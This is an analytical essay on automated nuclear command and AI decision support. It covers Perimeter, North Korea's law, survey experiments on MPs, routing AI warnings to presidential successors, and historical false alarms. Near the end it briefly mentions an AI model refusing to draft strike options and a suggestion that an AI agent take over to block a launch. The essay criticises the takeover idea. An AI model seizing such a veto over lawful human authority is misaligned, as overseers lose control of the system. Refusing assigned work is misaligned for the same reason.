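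In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however modern they might be. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter, but the remarks it quotes concern nuclear command in general, so they are weak evidence about Perimeter. None of these statements establishes whether Russia has changed the duty officers' role or added machine learning to the system.

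### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea is the only state known to have written automatic nuclear retaliation into a published law. Its parliament adopted the law on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013 that had required a final order from the supreme commander. The new law gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, but if his command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", in the official English translation. The strike would follow a plan "decided in advance" and target the hostile forces, including the place the attack came from and its command.

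The word "automatically" could mean that a machine fires the missiles or that officers carry out a prepared plan without waiting for another order. There is no public evidence that North Korea has a network of sensors and command rockets like Perimeter, so the second reading is more likely. The clause would then describe predelegation to human commanders, in wording that appears to leave them no choice.

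The trigger is far broader than the one reported for Perimeter. It requires only that an attack has put the command system "in danger", even if there has been no nuclear explosion or loss of contact with Kim. A conventional missile that hit one command bunker might be enough. Another article of the law permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership, even a non-nuclear one, is approaching. South Korea has openly planned strikes on that leadership in the event of war, and this article is probably meant to deter them.

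North Korea may also be exaggerating in the law what it would do, since it can publish a threat without intending to carry it out. But opponents cannot safely ignore the threat. If a US or South Korean commander wanted to destroy a radar or a communications center in a limited war, they would have to consider whether officers in Pyongyang would treat the strike as the start of an attack on nuclear command. In September 2023 North Korea also put its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution, which gave the policy a higher legal rank but did not clarify what "automatically" means.

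Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green predicted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation would appeal most to states that feared losing their ability to retaliate. They also thought a government that feared a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control. Automation is particularly tempting for a dictator because predelegation would give generals, who could plot against him, the means to act without him.

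### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in a 2019 essay, and again later, that the United States might need its own automated system. Their main concern was that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, understand it and order a response before the attack destroyed the command system. Schwartz and Horowitz quote them as saying the answer might be "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". It would detect an attack and direct forces to carry out responses the government had decided in advance.

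False alarms are a much greater danger for the American proposal than for Perimeter, because a system built for speed has to act on warning, while Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction because a real attack would probably involve more missiles and because radars had not detected any. A machine that launched on satellite warnings alone might have fired in response, whereas Perimeter should not have, because there had been no explosions.

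In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre use the Petrov case to argue that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that people use to recognize a false alarm. Engineers could program both of Petrov's clues as rules, so that an apparent attack with few missiles and no radar confirmation would never trigger a launch. But they could write such rules only for clues they had thought of beforehand. Machine learning might pick up more clues, but it would be harder to inspect how the system reached its decisions. Horowitz and colleagues warned that false data designed to fool a neural network can make it give a wrong answer with high confidence.

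Submarines let a lawful successor respond hours after an attack. This weakens the argument that a machine is needed because time is short, just as it weakens the case for predelegation. The remaining danger is that no successor survives or that the order cannot reach the submarines. Protecting successors and communications better would reduce that danger without creating a machine that could start a war.

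Retaliatory strikes from submarines may become less secure. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Nukes and AI*, former US arms-control official Chris McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" that AI would help opponents find submarines by picking out faint signals from noise. He thought the United States could not count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, did not think such detection was close, and he expected AI to help hide submarines as well as find them.

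Even if McGuire is right, automation would solve only part of the problem. It could speed up an order to submarines about to come under attack, provided the United States saw the attack coming and could reach them, but it could not help submarines that an enemy had already sunk without warning. Dispersing weapons more widely or keeping more submarines at sea would make the force harder to destroy in both cases.

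Like the secret US advance orders, Perimeter could do little to deter an attack, because the Soviet Union hid it from its opponent. But a government that announced such a system would have trouble proving that the system was switched on or that its software followed the published rules. A test could show that the command rockets transmit, but not which event would make the system fire them. If an opponent doubted the announcement, it might not be deterred. Even if it believed the announcement, it could still trigger a launch by accident.

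Opponents would also have a reason to interfere with the system. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics in which some teams knew of a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many players exploited it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that option launched a nuclear attack. The games suggest that a weakness in nuclear command can tempt the other side to strike first, although they did not test a dead hand.

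### Why Russia may have more reason for one

McGuire argues that automation would gain the United States very little. US crews train extensively and would probably follow a valid order, and the country has prepared for an attack that kills its leaders. Keeping the president in charge adds a few stressful minutes. In his view, Russia automated more because it trusted its people less and had a less professional military, so an automated system might be preferable there.

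Perimeter's design partly supports McGuire's explanation, because a signal that launches silo missiles directly removes the risk that their crews will refuse. But the reported sequence still relies on duty officers to fire the command rockets, so distrust of people cannot be the whole explanation. McGuire was also describing a rival's motives and offered no Russian evidence for them.

Other reasons do not depend on Russian soldiers being unreliable. Soviet leaders expected to have only minutes before missiles reached them. According to Podvig's book, the country's warning satellites did not cover every possible launch site, so some attacks would first appear on radar, when less time remained. These weaknesses made a backup order more valuable, but a machine did not have to give it. The duty officers could have had the same authority and sensor readings under a procedure that let them investigate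 and refuse.

Americans who reject an automated first decision are less firm about automating later ones. Vaddi imagined a president approving a general plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and hitting their targets without separate approval. US nuclear delivery systems have no such autonomy today. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now, but expected that AI might make further decisions once a nuclear war had begun. Someone who took over from a missing president partway through such a war might be unable to reverse those decisions.

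### Testing automated threats on British MPs and voters

A state might also automate its launch system to frighten an opponent into giving way. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out invites destruction in return. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Automating a launch might have a similar effect, because software doesn't factor in the consequences of a nuclear war unless someone programs it to.

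Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments, registering their predictions before they collected the data. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still under Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain must help defend. In the scenario, Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

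In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and US intelligence had confirmed that Russia had switched this AI system on. Respondents to the first survey were also told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override.

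| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person compared | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No clear difference: 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation: support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower |
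| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No clear difference: 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without |

In the first public survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. Contrary to three of the registered predictions, automation did not increase fear of Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those attitudes close to their limits.

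The result for MPs is harder to interpret because they became less willing to cross the line even though they did not think Russia more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected an automated threat to give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs also amounts to only about ten people, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

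The wording of the threat also seems to have mattered. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing Putin's line, an explicit nuclear threat under human control scored 0.39 points higher than a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, and automation added another 0.18. But in the share of MPs who supported crossing the line, automation accounted for about nine of the 13 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat. Whether the explicit nuclear threat or automation mattered more therefore depends on how the answers are scored. All the MPs also read the vague warning first, so its effect is harder to separate from that of question order.

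*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That fits the first public survey, but in the second only the credibility result was statistically significant, and among MPs only the willingness to back down was. The evidence covers one imagined crisis, in which respondents received a clear threat and were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would probably have conflicting intelligence about whether the machine was on. It might also doubt that a leader would give up control over an invasion he had chosen to start.

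### Why a credible threat may still be unsafe

The surveys measured what people believed about an automated system. They did not test how often its sensors would mistake a training flight for an attack, or whether anyone could switch it off in time. The public participants considered accidents more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might itself encourage an opponent to back down, so the threat could work partly because the machine might cause an accident.

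An automated threat can make opponents more cautious and still increase the danger of war. In an invented example, suppose an opponent defies a threat in 50% of crises when a human leader controls the weapons, and the leader then fires in 5% of those cases. Nuclear weapons are used in 2.5% of crises. Now suppose automation cuts defiance to 41%, a fall the same size as the one among MPs, but the machine always fires when defied. Nuclear weapons are then used in 41% of crises, about sixteen times as often, before counting any false alarms. Automation would have to cut defiance to 2.5% to keep the risk the same.

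A perfectly reliable machine might deter more people than that, but only if they believed it was reliable. The MPs read that Russia's system would launch automatically and that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on, yet on average they put the chance of nuclear use at only 39%. A government that made the same estimate could send its aircraft to Estonia expecting to avoid a nuclear attack, even if the machine worked exactly as announced.

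## Getting AI output to whoever now holds authority

In the United States a person has to order every launch, so an AI assessment is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. If the president does not answer, officers must decide where else to send it. The public accounts of US nuclear command cited here contain no procedure for passing AI output to a successor, or for handling it once the president can be reached again. Secret rules may exist. The rules proposed below are based on analysis of what is public about launch authority and how officers brief a president.

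The closest thing to a public guide is *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered on giving the president more time to decide. It describes the conference calls, advisers and tools that would support a decision. If the president is alive but out of contact, the Presidential Succession Act gives nobody else the right to decide, and officers have no obvious place to send the AI output. The study's claim that, thanks to the act, "there is always a legitimate decision maker" is therefore too strong.

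### What decision-support tools are meant to supply

Saltini and colleagues describe software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture, then calculates each incoming weapon's path, likely impact point and arrival time. Other programs track which US forces are ready, so staff don't have to ask each unit, and present response options with their consequences. Once a person has decided, software can write the launch message. Saltini and colleagues infer some of this, so their account is a better guide to what such tools could do than to what is in service.

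In the most urgent cases, a president in 2019 would probably have received all this by voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues compared such calls unfavourably with the hurricane models that presidents see in other emergencies. The Pentagon had approved the broad requirements for a visual tool in early 2018, and the Air Force was developing it when the study appeared. Such a tool would need to use accurate data, work wherever the president was, avoid delays and adapt to the president's preferences. But a display adapted to one president could confuse a successor who has never seen it. A standard version that every likely successor had practised using would avoid this.

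Predicting the consequences of a strike is harder than plotting the paths of missiles. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) proposes a model of Chinese decision-making that would estimate how China might respond to a US strike. In its hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A commander could also use the model to compare nuclear options by how likely each is to end or widen the war.

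Peters would treat the result as one input among several. The percentages would depend on the model's assumptions about Chinese aims and how much each side had at stake. A successor who saw only the numbers could mistake those assumptions for evidence.

### What US commanders have asked for

Strategic Command's leaders mainly want AI to save time. General Anthony Cotton, its commander in 2024, said he would much rather ask the president for "a couple of minutes" to produce options than "a couple of hours", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He talked about using AI to process surveillance data and report the status of his forces, and ruled out letting a computer choose the response.

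GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has described decision-support and wargaming tools that quickly model missions. Correll added that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technologies, partly because agencies keep intelligence data in separate systems. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical points of nuclear decision-making, so Correll's remarks describe aims more than working systems.

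Air Force officers also want AI to route messages. In 2025, Major General Ty Neuman told a symposium that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the decision maker to the forces. He was then head of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles. Signals would be going in many directions, he said, and a human operator could not tell which links an enemy might have compromised. Neuman also wanted a person to check the data, because if it was corrupt, nobody could tell whether the AI's output was sound. But an operator who cannot judge the links would struggle to check the data without a second copy of the message, sent by another path, to compare it with.

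Neuman was discussing orders sent down to the forces. The same software could carry warnings up to a leader on the move, but its choice of path could become a choice of recipient. The law has to determine who receives the output, even if software chooses the route. Otherwise, a program designed to reach any decision maker as fast as possible might deliver the output to the secretary of defense, who answered first but has no right to order a launch.

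At the same symposium, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, promised that a human would always make the decision and "that human will be the president". This is the legal position, but it doesn't tell engineers what the system should do when the president does not answer a call. The commander of Strategic Command would be well placed to give those instructions, since the Congressional Research Service notes that he develops the requirements for the NC3 system. Now would also be a good time to give them, because the Pentagon is modernizing nuclear command and integrating AI at the same time, according to a remark by Correll that Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

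### Addressing output to a person or an office

If AI output is addressed to the president as a person, it keeps going to that person, even when they cannot be reached, until someone changes the settings. Output addressed to the office can go to the new holder as soon as somebody records that the office has changed hands. The software should not make that change itself, for example after three unanswered calls, because US law does not treat silence as a transfer of power. Two officers in the command center could record the change together, after a confirmed death or a written declaration of incapacity, and note the evidence they relied on. Their entry would change who received the output, but it could not give anyone launch authority.

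Sending every serious warning to the president and the likely successors at the same time would remove much of the need to redirect warnings when authority passes. The vice president might then have read the warning before anyone knew the president was missing. US emergency conferences already include advisers who have no launch authority. But more people would see an alarming report that might be false, and if several of them believed they were in charge, each might act on it. Only the holder of launch authority should therefore receive a copy labelled "for decision", and all other copies should be labelled "for information".

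The successor must also be able to verify that the briefing is genuine, just as officers must verify the successor. In August 2026 Correll warned of deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns designed to sway decision-making, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. A vice president who had never seen the real display would be easy to deceive with a fake one.

### What the successor should see

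A successor needs current information more than the information the president saw, most of which will be out of date. But the successor also needs to know what the president did before losing contact. If the president orders a strike at minute 7 and loses contact at minute 8, a vice president who does not know about the order might order a second strike or miss the chance to stop the first. The successor should hear about existing orders first, and then about any plan the president had asked for.

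The president's preferences are less useful and could do harm. If staff mention that the president was leaning toward an option, a vice president with four minutes left may adopt it, even though the president had weaker evidence. Staff should leave these preferences out of the opening briefing but provide them if the successor asks.

Chambers and colleagues found that most people likely to take part in a nuclear decision have had very little exposure to the process. They also warn against procedures that push the president into deciding. A ranked list containing only strikes does this, so software that ranks options should always include waiting, with an estimate of which forces would survive the wait.

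### Whether a recommendation survives a change of leader

A warning can be sent without a recommendation, since a vice president who does not yet have the authority to give orders still needs to know that missiles are coming, if only to get to safety. But every recommendation should include the warning it is based on, so that the recipient can judge whether the reason for it still holds. If each recommendation carried that warning's reference number and time, software could automatically withdraw the recommendation when the warning changed.

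An AI recommendation should lapse when launch authority passes to a successor. Software ranks options against aims taken from the president's guidance, such as ending the war quickly or destroying the enemy's remaining missiles, and the successor may have different aims. The software's predictions of how an adversary would respond may also change, because Russia or China might respond differently to a country that has just lost its leader. A missile warning remains valid, since the missiles' paths do not depend on who is president.

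The main objection to producing a new ranking for the successor is that it wastes time. If the software needs one minute, that is a small part of a 30-minute missile flight, and the successor can still choose a prepared strike option from the book without any ranking. But if a new ranking takes ten minutes, the successor is better off seeing the old one, with a clear note of whose aims it served and what evidence was available at the time.

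Recommendations should also expire when the evidence or the leader's guidance changes, or after a fixed time, perhaps two or three minutes in a missile attack.

### What should accompany the output

A successor who joins partway through has not heard the discussion that produced the latest assessment, so each report or recommendation needs a short record attached.

| Item | What it should state |
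|---|---|
| Time | When the sensors took the readings, when the software processed them and when the output expires |
| Sources | Which sensors and intelligence reports contributed, and which have failed or gone silent |
| Confidence | A separate grade for the warning and for each prediction, and whether it is rising or falling |
| Model version | Which software produced the output, and whether other command posts use the same version |
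| Human dissent | Who disagrees with the output, and why |
| Changes | Orders given and evidence gained or lost since this recipient's last briefing |
| Status | For decision or for information, and who holds launch authority on what evidence |

Separate confidence grades for the attack warning and the ranking of response options matter because a leader might carry trust over from one to the other. High confidence that missiles are on the way is not evidence that the top-ranked option is best.

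The list of sources should show which have passed nuclear certification, a formal process for establishing that a system will work exactly as intended in a crisis. Hays notes that the main US warning satellites have passed, but newer networks of many smaller satellites may supply data without certification, and he asks how officials should weigh that data. If a language model writes the summary, each statement should also link to its source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists hallucinations, false statements a model makes up, among the hazards of bringing AI into nuclear command.

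The version number would mean nothing to a vice president, but it could help a duty officer compare the AI's output with the output at another command post. Different software versions may explain why the outputs differ, while matching outputs from the same version are weaker evidence than they appear.

Dissent is what is most likely to be lost when software condenses a discussion into a single assessment. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems, concludes that staff must keep the skills to challenge what machines produce. Any challenge they make must also reach the successor to be of use.

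Nobody could read the whole record aloud in an emergency, but a spoken summary could take about half a minute. For a vice president who joins twelve minutes after a launch at 10:00, it might be: "It is 10:12. Satellites and radar both show about 30 missiles heading for North America. The first will land at about 10:30. Confidence is high. One officer doubts the count because a radar has failed. The president has not answered since 10:08. We have no report that the president is dead, so this is for your information. No launch orders have gone out."

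### An illustrative attack, minute by minute

In this invented example, missiles leave Russia at minute 0 and land at minute 30. The president is alive, nobody has declared the president incapacitated, and no advance orders delegate authority to anyone else. The software takes a minute to rank options. Sending a launch order takes a minute and land-based missiles leave two minutes later, so sending must start by minute 27 to get them out of their silos in time.

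| Minute | Event | Who may order a launch | State of the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the launches | The president | Report 1 is current and uses satellite data only |
| 7 | Software ranks options | The president | Ranking 1 is current and relies on report 1 |
| 8 | The president does not answer | The president, whom nobody can reach | Report 1 and ranking 1 are current but unread |
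| 10 | Radar detects the missiles | The president, still out of contact | Report 2 is current; report 1 and ranking 1 are stale |
| 12 | The vice president joins the call | Still the president | Report 2 goes to the vice president for information |
| 15 | The president's line returns | The president, once officers have verified who is calling | Report 3 replaces report 2; there is no current ranking |
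| 18 | Software ranks options using the president's guidance | The president | Ranking 2 and an updated report are current |

At minute 12 the vice president can ask whether anyone has seen the president, tell staff which aims the software should use if authority passes, and move somewhere safer, but cannot order a launch. When the president returns, officers need about a minute to verify the caller, and a short briefing and a new ranking take about two more. That leaves the president nine minutes before minute 27, compared with up to 19 if the president had answered at minute 8.

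If the president had died at minute 9, the vice president would have been president on joining at minute 12 and could have ordered a launch. Report 2 would then have gone out for decision, and a new ranking would have followed a minute later. The sensor data and software would have been the same, so a mistake about whether the president had died could turn an information copy into a decision copy.

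Suppose officers make that mistake, and the vice president orders a launch at minute 14. The order reaches the crews at minute 15, just as the president comes back on the line, and the missiles leave at minute 17. The president has two minutes to stop them, and proving his or her identity takes about one. Officers should therefore tell the president about the launch order before they describe the attack. They could also tell the crews that the order is in doubt without waiting for the identity check to finish.

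By contrast, after a valid transfer under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the president's return at minute 15 would not restore launch authority, and decision copies would have to keep going to the vice president. The command center could then be talking to a healthy president who has no authority to give the order, which is another reason for the record to state who holds authority and on what evidence.

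### How a shorter flight removes steps

A missile from a submarine near the US coast might land in about 15 minutes, which leaves officers and leaders much less time. If the missiles are heading for the silos, an order to launch from those silos is useful only until minute 12.

If the telephone calls go as before, the president fails to answer at minute 8 and the vice president joins at minute 12, too late even for the half-minute briefing. The president's line returns as the warheads land. Launch under attack is impossible because nobody who may order a launch is in contact before the deadline. Even a president who answered at minute 8 would have only four minutes, and using one of them for a new ranking would be hard to justify. The software should skip the ranking and send a brief warning with the likely points of impact, so that leaders in danger can move.

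If the missiles are aimed at Washington instead, the silos may survive longer, but the president and vice president may be killed. A successor might take over after the explosions, when all the software's earlier output would be out of date, including its count of surviving US forces. Chambers and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what leaders will need to know after a nuclear strike and how quickly. Their list includes the damage, the state of both sides' forces and the attacker's likely motive, which could take hours to establish.

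## Holding back a warning or a recommendation

A person or a program can hold back a warning or recommendation before it reaches whoever has launch authority. Much of this is routine. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because the missiles were flying in harmless directions. Deciding whether to hold back a warning is much harder when the screens show an attack on the United States.

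### A call that nobody made, October 1979

On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, and the duty officer at the Pentagon command center decided against starting the "NUCFLASH" conference call that procedure required. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the officer knew one of three radars had reported the missile with high confidence and predicted that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. "Technically", Odom wrote, the officer should have started the call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The command center considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

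Odom was uneasy about the episode but did not criticize the decision. He wrote that he could have connected Brzezinski and Carter at once, but that the data was too uncertain for a confident decision. Uncertain data is a good reason not to ask a president for a launch order, but a weaker reason not to call, because a president can use even a doubtful warning to move somewhere safer.

### November 1979: false within six minutes

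On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning computer. Brown's explanation to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes a display showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The officers saw no need for the next step, a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

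The officers followed procedure, which required them to assess the warning before involving the president. Even so, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

Five days later, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or his defense secretary about the alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as propaganda. But Senator Gary Hart raised much the same issue with NORAD, whose officers answered that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. That justifies not waking Carter, but it would not justify leaving him uninformed afterwards, because a president may have to explain to a rival why American aircraft took off.

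Brown concluded that the system had worked, though he was also defending his own department. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980 and the night call to Brzezinski

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes the three alarms that the faulty chip caused in 1980. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. On 3 June it showed 2 missiles, then 200, and six minutes later 2,020. The Pentagon's screens began showing missiles twelve minutes into the alarm, and soon showed 220 as having already landed. Duty officers suspected an error from the start but still held a threat assessment conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

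Pacific Command launched its airborne command post only because that conference, itself a precaution, had begun. When the fault returned three days later, officers handled it without convening a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

The best-known story from these alarms comes from Brzezinski. Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later led the CIA, recalled it in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom rang again to say there were 2,200 missiles.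 One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

Sources disagree about when this happened. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November. Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. The journalist Eric Schlosser dates it to 3 June 1980 and gives the number of missiles as 220, according to Boing Boing (2016).

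The records from the time fit June better. Pentagon screens showed 220 missiles during the June alarm, and the jump from 200 to 2,020 at Strategic Air Command resembles the one in Gates's story. The June alarm lasted half an hour, long enough for three telephone calls, while officers settled the November one in under six minutes. The White House memo places the June alarm in the early morning. Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's conference call, and a National Security Archive headline quotes him calling it "eerie". But none of these papers mentions a call to Brzezinski, so he or Gates may have merged two alarms into one.

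Whichever date is correct, Brzezinski held the warning back for a few minutes and set himself a deadline. If the third call had come two minutes later, Carter would have heard about an all-out attack from an adviser who already favoured retaliation.

### Petrov, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite alarm that reported one American missile, then four more. The political scientist Nathan Orlando writes in a 2026 *Survival* article, quoted by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, that standard procedure required Petrov to report the warning to his superiors. Petrov waited for confirmation instead, and none came. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm.

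Orlando writes that Petrov did nothing, but in other accounts he reported the incident as a false alarm. The difference matters because a report gave his superiors the chance to question his judgement. Orlando also thinks they would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had reported an attack. That is doubtful, because Soviet procedure was normally to look for radar confirmation, and a person would still have had to give the order. Petrov kept a false warning from going further, but nobody knows how far it would have gone.

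### Four ways to withhold something

Petrov and the American duty officers knew what they were holding back and why. Superiors could ask for their reasons, and the officers could change their minds if radar detected missiles. AI decision support adds other ways to withhold a warning, and these lack some or all of those safeguards.

Software can suppress a warning that falls below a threshold. Suppose engineers set a program to display only objects with at least a 1% chance of being a missile. Years later, the program gives a real missile a 0.8% chance and doesn't display it. The duty officer, who might have investigated the signal, sees the same empty screen as on a quiet night. The engineers who chose the threshold never saw the signal either. Nobody on duty knows there was anything to decide, so nobody can object, and unless the program logs what it discards, investigators may never find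 out.

After a false alarm on 3 June 1980, NORAD installed a "software trap" meant to recognize the same error and block the false data (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*). The trap missed the error when it recurred on 6 June, and false missiles appeared on the screens, but officers dismissed them. If a filter like that wrongly blocked a real warning, officers would not see it on their screens.

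A filter that assesses objects one at a time can also miss an attack by many missiles. If thirty real missiles each produced a faint signal that scored 0.8%, the program would drop all thirty, although thirty faint signals appearing together are much more alarming than one. A running count of suppressed signals would show the officer the sudden jump without cluttering the screen.

Staff can also filter the options they show a leader, who then does not know what was left out. A vice president who has never seen the strike book is especially unlikely to notice a gap. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop wanted more research on how people react to the framing and pattern of options. Withholding a recommendation does less harm than withholding a warning, because a leader who knows about an attack can ask for other choices. Staff should be free to leave out an AI recommendation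 they consider reckless or illegal, as long as they tell the leader that it exists and why they left it out.

Finally, a model can fail or refuse to report. It might crash, lose its data or face a situation unlike any in its training. A general-purpose language model might refuse to draft strike options because its developer trained it to avoid helping with violence. Someone at the workshop suggested that an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch. That would be good if the launch was a mistake, but it would give software a veto that even the secretary of defense doesn't have under US law.

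When a warning model reports nothing, it may have failed, or there may be no missiles. A regular signal that the program is running would reveal a crash, but a running program can still miss missiles. Engineers can check for that by feeding it a simulated attack, but the false alarm of November 1979 began with a simulated attack. NORAD had earlier requested a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that warning systems must keep working without AI in case it fails. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. If one reported nothing while the others reported missiles, officers would know to investigate.

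### When to pass a warning on

An officer who has to decide whether to report a doubtful warning can make two mistakes. Reporting a false warning has a cost, C_false, which includes disturbing the leader and putting forces on alert. Withholding a real one has a cost, C_miss, because the leader loses the chance to respond or reach safety. If the warning has a probability *p* of being real, the average cost of reporting it is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the average cost of withholding it is *p* × C_miss. The officer should report when withholding would cost more:

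*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides gives *p* × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false, and therefore:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If, for illustration, a missed attack is 199 times as harmful as a false report, an officer should pass on any warning that has more than a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of being real. Even an officer who is 99% sure that a warning is false should then pass it on.

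The same formula applies to launching a weapon, but the costs may reverse. C_false becomes the cost of firing at a country that has not attacked, which could start a nuclear war. C_miss becomes the cost of holding fire during a real attack, which is smaller if submarines can still respond later. If C_false is 199 and C_miss is 1, the threshold is 199/200, or 99.5%. A warning with a 60% chance of being real would therefore justify an immediate call to the president but not a launch. The satellite-only warnings in the earlier Bayesian example, with chances of about 1% and 91%, also fall between the two thresholds.

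A state that could lose all its weapons in a first strike has more to lose by waiting. If holding fire during a real attack did 50 units of harm instead of 1, the state's threshold for firing would fall to about an 80% probability that the attack is real.

Under the 0.5% standard, the duty officer in October 1979 should have made the call unless he was more than 99.5% sure the missile was not real. Odom applied a similarly low standard to the conference over Soviet training missiles in March 1980. He thought officers might have avoided the conference, but considered it "prudent" based on what he heard on the line.

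Officers can also wait for better evidence, as Brzezinski did, although the formula only compares reporting now with never reporting. Waiting is sensible if a radar reading will arrive soon enough to leave time for a decision. When the leader may be out of contact, officers have less time to wait, because staff may need several minutes to find the lawful successor. Staff should start looking for both the leader and the successor at the first serious sign of an attack, even if the warning is still too weak to justify briefing either of them.

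If a commander's advance orders permit a launch once a certified warning arrives, certifying that warning is almost the same as launching, so the threshold for certifying it should be closer to 99.5% than to 0.5%. Officers could still send the commander a weaker warning if they clearly marked it as not meeting the conditions in the orders.

### Whether anyone can measure the costs

One objection is that nobody can quantify the harm of a nuclear war, or of a president losing the chance to prevent one. The probability is uncertain as well, and officials have not always wanted outsiders to study it. One memo published by the National Security Archive objected to a study of the false alarms because it could lead to "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in command and communications.

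But refusing to estimate the costs does not avoid the judgement. Any threshold implies a ratio between them, whoever chose it and for whatever reason:

| Threshold for reporting | How many times worse a missed attack is than a false report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.5% | 199 |
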